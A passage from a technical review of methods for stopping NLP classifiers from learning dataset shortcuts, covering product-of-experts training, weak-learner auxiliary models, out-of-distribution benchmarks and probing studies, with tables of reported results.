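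Restricting an auxiliary model's input doesn't guarantee that the model learns only the shortcut. BERT's representations reflect meaning as well as wording, so the similarity measures probably contain a little information about the real task. Mahabadi and colleagues also accept that the second sentence alone can contain information the task needs. For example, "Everyone on Earth is asleep" is unlikely to follow from any first sentence, and a good model should take that into account.

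The larger limitation is that a restricted auxiliary covers only the shortcut its designers had in mind. Mahabadi and colleagues tested this on HANS and on a "hard" subset of MNLI, the pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the second sentence. The second-sentence auxiliary raised BERT's accuracy on the hard subset from 77.6% to 79.2%, but HANS accuracy was 60.4%, slightly below the 61.9% from ordinary training. The overlap auxiliary raised HANS accuracy to 66.3% but barely changed accuracy on the hard subset. Only training with both auxiliaries improved both scores, to 78.6% on the hard subset and 68.0% on HANS.

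### Weak learners for unknown shortcuts

Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned TinyBERT, a two-layer model with about 4 million parameters, on the same MNLI examples as the main model, without specifying any shortcut. It reached 67% accuracy on new MNLI pairs, compared with 84% for BERT-base. On HANS, it was right on 99.8% of the pairs where overlap gives the correct answer and 0.4% of the pairs where it doesn't, so it answered "entailment" for almost every pair.

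To see what else TinyBERT had learned, they took the 1,000 training examples on which it was most confidently wrong and sorted them by hand. In 43% of them, it had answered "contradiction" and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had answered "entailment" and the sentences shared at least five words. In one such pair, the first sentence describes New Kingston as a commercial centre with few attractions for visitors, and the second describes it as one with many attractions for tourists. Earlier researchers had identified these two shortcuts in separate studies. TinyBERT also tended to answer "contradiction" when it saw gloomy words like "dull" and "boring". But the check covered only mistakes, so it doesn't show how TinyBERT got its correct answers.

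There are other ways to make a learner weak. In a second 2020 paper, Utama and colleagues gave the auxiliary the same architecture as the main model but trained it on only 2,000 MNLI examples. *Just Train Twice*, by Liu and colleagues, stops training the first model early. *Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues, 2020) uses a loss that gives more weight to examples the auxiliary already predicts well, which reinforces whatever it learned first. All of these methods rely on the auxiliary learning the shortcut before it learns the task.

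When researchers do know the shortcut, a restricted auxiliary may still be the better choice. *Guide the Learner* compares auxiliaries almost directly on FEVER, using the same kind of loss. On a test set that balances out the clues in the claims, the main model scored 62.6% with TinyBERT as its auxiliary and 65.2% with a full-sized BERT that saw only the claim. The gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is suggestive at most.

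### Frozen or trained together

Clark, He and Sanh all train the auxiliary first and then freeze it. This takes two training runs, but the auxiliary's predictions on the training set stay fixed, so researchers can compute them once and store them. They can also inspect or calibrate the auxiliary before it affects the main model's training.

Mahabadi and colleagues train both models in one run, mainly for convenience. They block the auxiliary's loss from updating the shared sentence encoder, because otherwise the encoder would learn to make the shortcut easy to read and the main model would inherit it. At the start of joint training, the auxiliary is still close to guessing and has almost no effect on the main model's training. If networks learn shortcuts early, the main model could learn the shortcut before the auxiliary is good enough to prevent it.

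Mahabadi and colleagues report results similar to Clark's, but the two teams also used different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. The published figures are also uncertain. *Guide the Learner* reran Mahabadi's joint product-of-experts code and got 63.6% on HANS, compared with 66.3% in the original paper.

### How weak is weak enough?

Sanh and colleagues tested this by using BERT models of several sizes, from 4.4 million to 41.4 million parameters, as the weak learner. The table gives the main model's accuracy with the smallest and largest weak learners.

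| Auxiliary | MNLI | HANS, overlap gives the right answer | HANS, overlap gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| 4.4 million parameters | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| 41.4 million parameters | 28% | 3% | 97% |

With the largest auxiliary, the main model learned to answer "not entailment" to almost every HANS pair, so its result in the last column is misleading on its own. It scored 50% on HANS overall, the same as guessing, and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing among three labels. This is over-absorption on real data, and it affected the task itself as well as the shortcut.

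Sanh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the gradients. A bigger auxiliary is right and confident on more of the training set, so the main model learns mostly from the few examples that the auxiliary gets confidently wrong. Another likely contributor is that the auxiliary predicts on the same examples it trained on. A larger auxiliary can memorise more of them, which makes it more confident than its accuracy on new data justifies.

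With TinyBERT, a small model, as the auxiliary, the main model still got many counterexamples wrong. It scored 75% on HANS counterexamples that merely reuse words from the first sentence, but only 36% on those that copy an unbroken phrase from it. TinyBERT got every counterexample of the second kind wrong, so it had certainly learned the pattern, but it probably wasn't confident enough in it. Larger auxiliaries improved the main model's score on counterexamples up to a point, while its MNLI accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply.

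The right size for the auxiliary model also depends on the task. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the product-of-experts loss with TinyBERT lowered the main model's score from 88.7 to 83.1. The score on passages with added misleading sentences rose only from 54.0 to 54.9. Adding back some of the ordinary loss raised the two scores to 86.5 and 56.8. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT had learned more useful things on SQuAD than on MNLI, so removing everything it had learned was a mistake.

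### When the auxiliary gets the answer for the right reason

In the product of experts, a confident, correct auxiliary shrinks the main model's gradient no matter how the auxiliary reached its answer. Suppose an auxiliary labels the pair "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "A man is making music" as entailment. It might have used the repeated words "a man is", or it might have learned that playing a guitar is making music. In the second case, the auxiliary has learned part of the real task, and the main model learns less from a useful example.

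*Guide the Learner* tries to separate these cases by looking at which words each model used. For every word, it takes the gradient of the predicted label's logit with respect to the word's input vector, multiplies the two element by element, and measures the length of the result. This gives each model a list of scores, one per word. The cosine similarity of the two lists, ρ, is near 1 when the models rely on the same words and near 0 when they rely on different ones. The loss is then a mixture:

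$$L = \rho^{*}\, L_{\text{PoE}} + \alpha\,(1-\rho^{*})\, L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \rho^{*} = \rho^{\,(\hat p_y)^{\beta}}$$

$L_{\text{PoE}}$ is the product-of-experts loss, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\hat p_y$ is the combined probability of the correct label, and α and β are settings, both equal to 1 on MNLI. If ρ is 0.3 and the combined probability is 0.97, ρ* is about 0.31, so most of the loss is ordinary and the main model can still learn from the example. With the same ρ and a combined probability of 0.05, ρ* is about 0.94 and the loss is almost entirely product-of-experts. The repair therefore restores weight to examples the two models get right in different ways, and preserves the strong effect of counterexamples.

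Over six runs with BERT-base, this matched the plain product of experts on HANS (68.1% against 68.0%) and beat it on MNLI (82.8% against 81.1%). A simpler method, Sanh's fixed mixture of the two losses, got 66.6% on HANS and 83.3% on MNLI, so some of the benefit comes from adding ordinary loss. On FEVER, comparing word scores added 1.8 points on the balanced test set, again about the size of the variation between runs.

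The method can down-weight an example even when the models share no shortcut. If the auxiliary has learned the real task and the main model solves it using the same words, ρ is high and the example still loses weight, because ρ measures only how similar the models are.

*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) changes the auxiliary instead of the loss. On MNLI and FEVER, it compares small models trained to choose among all the labels with models trained on yes-or-no questions. The models that chose among all the labels were slower to become confident on examples that fit the shortcut, and they began to get counterexamples right sooner. An auxiliary should instead learn the shortcut quickly and keep getting counterexamples wrong. The paper attributes the problem to the softmax. Because the probabilities must sum to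 one, evidence against one label counts as evidence for the others, so a model can become confident for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

Their auxiliary is a set of "bias experts", one per label, each a 4-million-parameter model answering a yes-or-no question such as "entailment or not?". They also weight each expert's training examples using an ordinary auxiliary's probability $q$ for the correct label. Examples with the expert's own label get weight $q^{\alpha}$, which favours easy ones, and all other examples get $(1-q)^{\alpha}$, which favours hard ones. This is meant to stop the entailment expert from learning that a negation word means "not entailment", since that shortcut belongs to the contradiction expert. As a side effect, the rule also favours non-entailed pairs with heavy word overlap, which should weaken the entailment expert's own shortcut. The weighting is mild at α = 0.2,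 the value they used on MNLI, where a probability of 0.1 still gives an easy-favouring weight of 0.63.

For the main model, they pass the experts' outputs through a softmax and use the result in a product of experts. They then remove each part in turn to see what it contributes. Every version uses BERT-base as the main model.

| Auxiliary | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary small models | 83.1% | 67.9% |
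| Ordinary models with the weighting | 82.8% to 83.0% | 68.5% |
| One expert per label, no weighting | 82.8% | 70.0% |
| One expert per label, with the weighting | 82.7% | 72.6% |

Most of the gain came from HANS pairs that only reuse words. Accuracy on counterexamples of this kind was 84%, against 66% for Sanh's method, but it was only 26% on counterexamples that copy an unbroken phrase. Jeon and colleagues also varied how long they trained the experts. When the experts were trained for 2,000 steps, the main model scored 83.8% on MNLI and 68.0% on HANS. When they were trained for 10,000 steps, it scored 83.3% and 71.0%. Training time is therefore another way to set the strength of the auxiliary, and at least in this range it is more predictable than model size.

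### Do networks really learn shortcuts first?

Weak learners depend on this assumption, and until recently most of the support for it was experimental. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, call the assumption "tenuous" and prove a version of it for a two-layer network. Each input is a long string of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, and the third entry is a shortcut that usually matches the label. The shortcut is simpler by design because it uses only one entry, while the real rule combines two.

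The network learns the third entry first, and its weight on that entry grows exponentially. Once the network fits most examples well, the gradients shrink and the real rule stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on counterexamples. This happens even when there is enough training data that the network would learn the real rule if the third entry carried no information. However, the full proof assumes that the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. When that share stays fixed, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule too, in separate neurons, and keeps the shortcut. A weak learner trained on such data would be useful early in training and harmful later, when it has learned both the shortcut and the real rule.

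*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) contains a similar proof for a simplified network model. This proof is also conditional, requiring the shortcut to be strong enough relative to the real feature, which the paper calls the "simplicity bias condition". Neither proof covers a pretrained language model, which has already learned a great deal about both negation words and inference.

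In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, every example contains the shortcut feature. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that this is also true of standard debiasing benchmarks but rarely true of real data. They agree that shortcuts are easier to learn, but say that weak learners also need shortcuts to be common. They measure this by *prevalence*, the share of examples containing any feature that noticeably shifts the odds of a label. Prevalence is 100% in the standard benchmarks. It is 8% in COCO, a large photo collection in which skateboarders are disproportionately male, and 15% in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores known for racial bias.

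Most examples in such data are neutral, meaning they don't contain the shortcut. The auxiliary model can fit them only by learning the real task. Once it does, the debiasing method treats them as biased and gives them little weight, so the main model learns little from the examples that teach the task most cleanly.

Kuang and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, using *Learning from Failure*. That method weights each example by the auxiliary's loss divided by the sum of the two models' losses, so examples on which the auxiliary has a low loss count for little. Their fix, *Debias in Destruction*, damages the real feature in the auxiliary's inputs. For images, they cut each image into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the digit's shape but keeps its colour. The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set.

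| Training data | Ordinary training | *Learning from Failure* | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten colours each tied to a digit | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| One colour tied to a digit | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| No colour tied to a digit | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

Without the fix, debiasing lowered performance by more than 20 points whenever the shortcut was rare or absent. This is worrying because people who need a weak learner don't know in advance how common the shortcut is. Kuang and colleagues tested methods that reweight examples, but the product of experts should have the same problem.

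For text, Kuang and colleagues shuffle the words of each sentence. They tested this with BERT on MNLI, grouping examples by label and by whether the second sentence contains a negation word, and measured accuracy on the worst group. Ordinary training scored 76.4%. *Just Train Twice* lowered this to 73.0%, and adding shuffled words raised it back to 75.7%. Shuffling helped more on a dataset of online comments, where the worst group's accuracy was 50.9% with ordinary training, 59.5% with *Just Train Twice* and 65.9% with shuffling added. They describe the performance as still "far from satisfactory".

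Shuffling is another way to restrict the input, one that requires researchers to know what the task depends on instead of what the shortcut is. That is usually easier, but the change to the input has to suit the task. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, for example, Kuang and colleagues removed the colour and left the shapes alone. An auxiliary trained on shuffled words can still detect negation and word overlap, but not whether the second sentence copies an unbroken phrase, which is one of the clues HANS tests. It could also learn that "guitar" goes with "music".

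### What the absorbing term should contain

An absorbing term has to carry the unwanted pattern and little of the wanted one. Researchers can check an auxiliary model for both before they train the main model. They can test whether it relies on the shortcut by running it on counterexamples. TinyBERT scored 0.4% on HANS counterexamples, which is very clear evidence that it does. Examples without the shortcut can then be used to test whether the model has learned the task, and the ideal score on these is chance. TinyBERT scored 47% on the hard subset of MNLI, where chance is about a third. Some of the difference comes from word overlap, which that subset doesn't remove, and some probably comes from real inference.

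The same conditions apply when the absorbing term is a prompt, vector or adapter. In Wichers and colleagues' arithmetic data, an instruction to agree with the user contains no arithmetic. An adapter trained on the same examples would learn both agreement and arithmetic, leaving little training pressure on a second adapter trained beside it to learn the arithmetic. Riché and colleagues avoid this by training the absorbing adapter on the trait alone.

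## What debiased models do on new data and what they still encode

Researchers usually score a debiased main model on an *adversarial test set*, which contains many counterexamples to the shortcut, and on an ordinary test set, which resembles the training data. A good debiasing method raises the adversarial score without lowering the ordinary score by much.

### Accuracy on tests aimed at the shortcut

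The table gives both scores, with the adversarial one first. VQA-CP is the set of image questions whose common answers change between training and testing. FEVER-Symmetric rebalances the fact-checking data so that each claim appears with each label, and a claim's wording alone doesn't predict its label. Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to reading passages. BERT means BERT-base, and BiDAF is an older reading-comprehension network. The figures after ± are standard deviations across random seeds, where reported.

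| Study | Main model | Tests | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Main variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 2019 | BERT | HANS / MNLI | 62.4 / 84.2 | 67.9 / 83.0 | Learned-mixin with penalty: 66.2 / 84.0 |
| Clark and colleagues, 2019 | BiDAF | Adversarial SQuAD / SQuAD | 42.5 / 80.6 | 47.2 / 78.6 | Learned-mixin with penalty: 51.8 / 75.9 |
| Clark and colleagues, 2019 | Image-question network | VQA-CP only | 39.2 | 39.9 | Learned-mixin with penalty: 52.1 |
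| Mahabadi and colleagues, 2019 | BERT | HANS / MNLI | 61.9 ± 1.9 / 84.5 | 66.3 ± 0.6 / 84.2 | Debiased focal loss: 69.3 ± 0.2 / 84.0 |
| Mahabadi and colleagues, 2019 | BERT | FEVER-Symmetric / FEVER | 56.5 / 86.0 | 66.3 / 86.5 | Debiased focal loss: 64.0 / 83.1 |
| Sanh and colleagues, 2020 | BERT | HANS / MNLI | 62.4 / 84.5 ± 0.3 | 68.8 / 81.4 ± 0.4 | Ordinary loss added: 67.9 / 83.3 ± 0.2 |
| Sanh and colleagues, 2020 | BERT | FEVER-Symmetric / FEVER | 55.1 ± 1.5 / 85.6 ± 0.3 | 60.0 ± 3.3 / 82.0 ± 0.5 | Ordinary loss added: 57.9 ± 1.4 / 85.3 ± 0.6 |

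Product-of-experts training raised accuracy on HANS by 4.4 to 6.3 points for all three teams, even though they built their auxiliary models differently. The gain is probably real, but 69% is still a modest score on a test where guessing gets 50%.

The overall HANS score also combines a large gain with a large loss. Sanh's product-trained model gained 30 points on the counterexamples and lost 17 on the pairs where word overlap gives the right answer. The two halves count equally, so the overall score rose by 6.3 points. Across six runs, the model's scores on the two halves had standard deviations of 5.9 and 8.1 points. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs on HANS but published single scores, so their ranking of BERT methods may not be reliable.

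Unlike these tests, Clark's artificial datasets show how well a perfectly debiased model would do. The researchers added the shortcut token themselves, so they could train a comparison model on the same sentences with the token randomised and treat its score as the ceiling. When the token matched the label 80% of the time, ordinary training scored 69.4% on test data with random tokens, the product of experts scored 76.3%, and the ceiling was 78.9%. The product recovered about 72% of the lost accuracy. On the two-group dataset that breaks the independence assumption, it recovered only about 55%, while the learned-mixin recovered 80%. In both cases the auxiliary was given exactly the token that the researchers had added, an advantage that no real dataset offers.

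### The cost on ordinary data

Product-of-experts training lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 0.3 to 3.2 points, with the largest drop coming from Sanh's TinyBERT auxiliary. Adding the ordinary loss back in that setup reduced the drop to 1.2 points and kept 5.5 of the 6.3 points gained on HANS.

Weaker main models lose more in-distribution accuracy when debiased. Mahabadi and colleagues compared BERT with InferSent, a sentence-encoding network from 2017, on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), a predecessor of MNLI with the same kind of "hard" subset.

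| Main model and loss | SNLI test | SNLI hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 90.5% | 80.5% |
| BERT, product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% |
| BERT, debiased focal loss | 89.6% | 83.0% |
| InferSent, ordinary | 84.2% | 68.9% |
| InferSent, product of experts | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| InferSent, debiased focal loss | 73.5% | 73.1% |

With the focal loss, InferSent did equally well on both sets, so it had almost stopped benefiting from clues in the second sentence. It also lost nearly 11 points on ordinary data, while BERT, which could use other evidence, lost about one.

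Confidence regularisation aims to avoid this drop in ordinary accuracy by softening a teacher model's predictions instead of shrinking the loss. Utama and colleagues report a seven-point gain on an adversarial inference test and a slight improvement on ordinary data. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) build the auxiliary model from the main model's lower layers and train both together. They report high ordinary accuracy on three tasks and better adversarial scores than earlier methods on two of them.

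*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a single-author paper from April 2026, reports that debiasing a 14-million-parameter model lowered its accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, from 89.3% to 89.1%. The paper's main evidence of debiasing is a drop in "bias agreement" from 49.85% to 45.00%. Bias agreement is the share of test examples on which the main model gives the same answer as a model that sees only the second sentence.

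This is weak evidence. The loss is not a product of experts, despite the paper's title. It divides each example's weight by p^1.5, where p is the auxiliary model's confidence in the label it rates most likely, whether or not that label is correct. A counterexample on which the auxiliary model is confidently wrong therefore loses weight, even though it should have the strongest effect on training.

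The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the auxiliary as often as the auxiliary is right, but the paper gives two values for the auxiliary's accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%. If 57.7% is correct, a main model with 89.1% accuracy would have to agree with the auxiliary on at least 46.8% of the examples, so the debiased model's 45.00% would be impossible. If 45.8% is correct, the debiased model agrees about as often as a perfect one would. The paper's plot of debiasing strength shows simulated results, and it reports no repeated runs and no scores on HANS or the hard subset. A separate check on 150 difficult pairs favours the debiased model by 82.7% to 78.9%, but no number of correct answers out of 150 gives 78.9%.

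### Training data without counterexamples

Earlier calculations suggested that when no training example contradicts the shortcut, debiasing can only slow the main model's learning of it. *Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) comes close to testing this with SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a stretch of words in a passage. The shortcut is the answer's position relative to the nearest word that also appears in the question. For example, if the passage includes "in 1924" and the question asks "in what year", the answer comes just after the shared word "in". A model can learn to look to the right of shared words without understanding the question.

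They filtered the training set in four ways:

- answers that come after the nearest shared word (33,256 examples)
- answers that come before it (25,191)
- answers that contain it (21,266)
- answers directly next to it on either side (30,003)

They then trained BERT-base on each subset and tested it on answers in every position. On answers just before a shared word, a model trained on the full dataset had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) of 92.5, while a model trained only on answers that come after a shared word scored 71.6.

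The best auxiliary tested is a BERT model whose only input is a row of flags marking which passage words also occur in the question. With this auxiliary and the learned-mixin, the score rose from 71.6 to 82.7, recovering about half of the drop. Across the four subsets, the same combination beat ordinary training on 18 of the 19 groups of unseen positions, by up to 11 points, but scored one to five points lower on positions that appeared in training. Slower learning of the shortcut would produce a partial recovery like this, although the experiment doesn't test whether the gain disappears with longer training.

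Another auxiliary, a fixed rule that gives equal probability to every word in a certain position relative to a shared word, did serious damage. When trained on the subset where answers come after shared words, the plain product with this rule scored 25.2 on answers just before a shared word, compared with 71.6 for ordinary training. The formula printed in the paper may explain the result. For this subset, it selects the words just before a shared word instead of those after it, so the main model would learn to avoid the positions where it later failed. The formula could be a misprint, but training on the subset with answers before shared words produced the opposite failure, 29.1 against 74.1. The learned-mixin, which can switch off an unhelpful auxiliary, raised both scores to slightly above those of ordinary training.

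With the full SQuAD training set, the flag-based auxiliary with the learned-mixin lowered the score by 0.6 points on questions that share words with the passage. On questions that share none, it raised the score from 67.1 to 80.4, but Shinoda and colleagues warn that this group has only 15 examples.

### Other shortcuts and other datasets

Gains against one shortcut mostly don't carry over to another. Each of Mahabadi's two auxiliary models helped only on the test aimed at its own shortcut. The overlap auxiliary's gain of 0.4 points on the hard subset of MNLI was about equal to the spread between runs (0.3).

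Sanh's TinyBERT auxiliary had learned both the overlap and the negation clues, but product-trained BERT scored 76.5% (± 0.6) on the hard subset, against 77.0% (± 0.4) for ordinary training. The gap between the ordinary and hard sets shrank from 7.6 to 4.8 points, so the model probably did rely less on the second sentence. However, its overall accuracy fell so much that its score on the hard subset didn't improve.

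The most demanding test uses other datasets for the same task. Mahabadi et al. and Sanh et al. both trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on inference data from other sources. The table shows the six test datasets that both teams used.

| Target dataset | Mahabadi: ordinary | Mahabadi: product | Sanh: ordinary | Sanh: product | Sanh: product plus ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail (science questions) | 67.6 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
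| SPR (roles of people and things in events) | 59.9 | 62.5 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 60.5 |
| DPR (what a pronoun refers to) | 49.5 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | 53.2 | 53.5 | 54.4 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| AddOne (sentences with an added adjective) | 87.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 87.3 |
| GLUE diagnostic (many kinds of inference) | 54.1 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Only SciTail and SPR show clear gains for both teams. Most other changes are under one point, while the two teams' ordinary models differ by up to two points on the same dataset. Sanh's product-trained model lost six points on the GLUE diagnostic, which covers the widest range of phenomena.

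In Mahabadi's full results, product-of-experts training raised accuracy on all ten datasets outside MNLI, by 1.1 points on average. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 0.5 points on the two MNLI test sets, which contain much the same clues as SNLI, so using those clues still improves accuracy there. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), which trains its auxiliary model on only 2,000 examples, also reports an average gain of 1.1 points for models trained on MNLI and tested on other datasets.

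For both transfer tables, the teams tuned the strength of debiasing separately for each target, using labelled examples from that target. Mahabadi and colleagues justify this on the grounds that datasets contain different amounts of the original bias. Someone with labelled examples from the target could also train on them, so the tables probably overstate how much debiasing helps someone without them.

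### The dispute over out-of-distribution tests

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle et al., 2020) argues that many published gains on VQA-CP come from exploiting how the test was built. VQA-CP's creators grouped questions by their opening words and answers, then assigned each group to either training or testing. As a result, the answer frequencies for each kind of question are roughly inverted between the two sets, so answers that are common in training tend to be rare in testing.

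For example, suppose "yes" is the right answer to 80% of a certain kind of question in training and 20% in testing. Without looking at a picture, a model that guessed at random in the training proportions would be right on 32% of the test questions. One that guessed in the inverted proportions would be right on 68%, and one that always answered "no" would be right on 80%.

Teney and colleagues tried tricks of this kind on the real benchmark. One method draws random answers in inverted proportions. Another blocks the top-scoring answer of an ordinarily trained model. A third trains a model to give low scores to correct answers when the question is paired with an unrelated image, an approach close to published debiasing methods. They also held out 8,000 training questions to measure ordinary accuracy.

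| Method | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions | All test questions | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Clark's learned-mixin with penalty | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 | Not reported |
| Random answers, inverted proportions | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Favourite answer forbidden | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
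| Unrelated images, strong setting | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

Random guessing beat Clark's best model on yes/no and number questions. Most of that model's 13-point overall gain comes from those two types, and on all other questions it is only about three points ahead of Teney's ordinary model. The usual check on ordinary data did not reveal this problem because researchers retrained their models on VQA v2, the more balanced dataset from which VQA-CP comes. Methods have little answer bias to invert there. The strong unrelated-images setting lost 10.5 points on the held-out questions but only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2.

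VQA-CP rewards over-absorption, because a main model that has learned the shortcut backwards does badly on most data but well on a test with inverted frequencies. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of their entropy penalty on the test set, so they could have selected such a model without noticing.

The criticism applies unevenly to the text benchmarks. HANS has as many pairs that follow the clue as contradict it, and FEVER-Symmetric balances its labels, so reversing the shortcut doesn't raise the overall score on either. The hard subsets of MNLI and SNLI are more vulnerable. They consist entirely of examples that a classifier given only the second sentence gets wrong, so a model that had learned those clues backwards would score undeservedly well.

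Researchers who develop these methods have partly answered the criticism, in some cases before it was made. Clark and colleagues argue that it's still useful to know how much the penalty can do, even when they tune it on the test set. Their plain product has no such penalty to tune. Mahabadi and colleagues fixed the focal loss's γ at 2 and separately reported a version tuned on HANS. Searching over five values on the test set raised the score from 69.3% to 72.0%. That 2.7-point gain is more than half of what the plain product gained over ordinary training.

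A weak learner can serve as the auxiliary model without any knowledge of the shortcut or of how the test was built, but it lowers accuracy more on ordinary data. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* reports that the product of experts scored 2.2 points lower on MNLI with a weak learner than with a known shortcut. To reduce this loss, the paper uses *annealing*, which gradually flattens the auxiliary's predictions so that the later steps resemble ordinary training. Weak learners still require choosing a strength, and picking the auxiliary's size by looking at HANS is again tuning on the test.

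Teney and colleagues would keep using VQA-CP. They recommend testing the same trained model on both the adversarial set and questions held out from the training set, judging it on the "other" questions, and averaging results over several seeds when differences are small. Under a milder setting, training with unrelated images gained 2.0 points on the "other" questions in the adversarial set and lost 2.3 in the held-out data. They read this as a sign of a real improvement, although the two changes nearly cancel.

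### Measuring what the representations contain

Even a fair test set measures only a model's answers. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) examined the model's internal representations. BERT turns each sentence pair into one vector, and a final layer uses that vector to predict the label. They froze the fine-tuned BERT and trained a simple linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict something else from the vector, such as whether every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

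They built probes for three clues: word overlap, whether the second sentence copies an unbroken phrase from the first, and whether the second sentence contains any of 27 negation words. Each probing dataset has equal numbers of examples with and without the clue. They reimplemented all the debiasing methods in one codebase and trained each model with five random seeds.

A probe's accuracy can mislead because a probe may succeed by memorising its training data. They therefore also measured *compression*, which rewards a probe for learning quickly from few examples. The method trains the probe on a small block of data, counts the bits needed to encode the labels of the next block given the probe's predictions, adds that block to the training data, and repeats. If the total is $L_{\text{online}}$ bits for $n$ examples with $K$ possible labels, then:

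$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

A compression of 1 means the probe did no better than guessing. The overlap probe for MNLI has 18,542 training examples and two labels, so guessing takes 18,542 bits. A compression of 3.2 reduces that to about 5,800 bits, and 4.9 to about 3,800.

The table gives compression for models trained on MNLI, along with their accuracy on the matching HANS counterexamples.

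| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Copied phrase: compression | Copied phrase: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT, not fine-tuned | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 38.9% ± 18.8 | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 6.5% ± 3.0 |
| Product of experts, frozen TinyBERT | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 63.5% ± 5.5 | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 13.2% ± 4.2 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.2 ± 0.1 | 73.1% ± 6.6 | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 27.2% ± 5.2 |
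| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.9 ± 0.3 | 74.0% ± 5.8 | 4.7 ± 0.2 | 57.6% ± 9.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes the clues easier to extract, and debiasing makes them easier still. All eight debiased MNLI models had higher compression than the ordinarily fine-tuned model on both clues. Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that current debiasing methods make predictions less biased but are a poor way to learn unbiased representations.

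The finding is stronger for some methods and datasets than for others. On SNLI, two of the seven debiased models had lower compression for overlap than ordinary fine-tuning, and the three product-of-experts models were only 0.3 to 0.4 higher, within one standard deviation. For negation words on FEVER, the three product-of-experts models scored 3.00 to 3.12, compared with 2.97 (± 0.10) for ordinary fine-tuning. Debiased focal loss produced the largest increases.

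They also correlated compression with improvement on the adversarial tests. Six of the seven correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negation words on MNLI was −0.26. Each uses only six to eight models, too few for any of the seven to be significant at the 5% level by itself. Varying one method gave a more convincing result. When they raised the focal loss's γ from 1 to 4 and kept everything else the same, both MNLI overlap clues became easier to extract.

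### Why debiasing might make a shortcut easier to extract

Compression for overlap rose from 3.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to an average of 4.3 with debiasing. A general increase in the information the models keep can't account for this rise. Mendelson and Belinkov checked for such an increase with nine standard probes for linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb. Compression for tense rose only from 2.4 to an average of 2.5, a change about the size of the spread between runs.

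The probe might also be detecting the label. Overlap usually goes with entailment in MNLI, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the model predicts entailment. Repeating the analysis on examples from one label at a time showed the same trends, which makes this explanation unlikely too.

The mathematics of debiasing suggests another explanation. When the auxiliary is overconfident, the main model lowers its training loss by predicting against the shortcut, which requires detecting it. Stronger debiasing should then make the shortcut easier to extract, as it did when γ increased. The main model clearly predicted against the shortcut on the artificial two-group dataset.

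However, a model that has learned the task properly might also need to detect the clue. To see that "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", it helps to notice that the sentences share all their words, so word order matters. Mendelson and Belinkov similarly suggest that easier access to negation isn't necessarily bad, because negation is part of what sentences mean.

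These two explanations predict different results on HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer. A model that treats overlap as evidence against entailment should get worse on these pairs, while one that uses overlap as a signal to check word order should not. Mendelson and Belinkov report results only on pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer. Sanh's model, trained using a product of experts with a TinyBERT auxiliary, got worse on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer, so treating overlap as evidence against entailment probably plays some part, at least for that method.

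### Encoding a shortcut and using it

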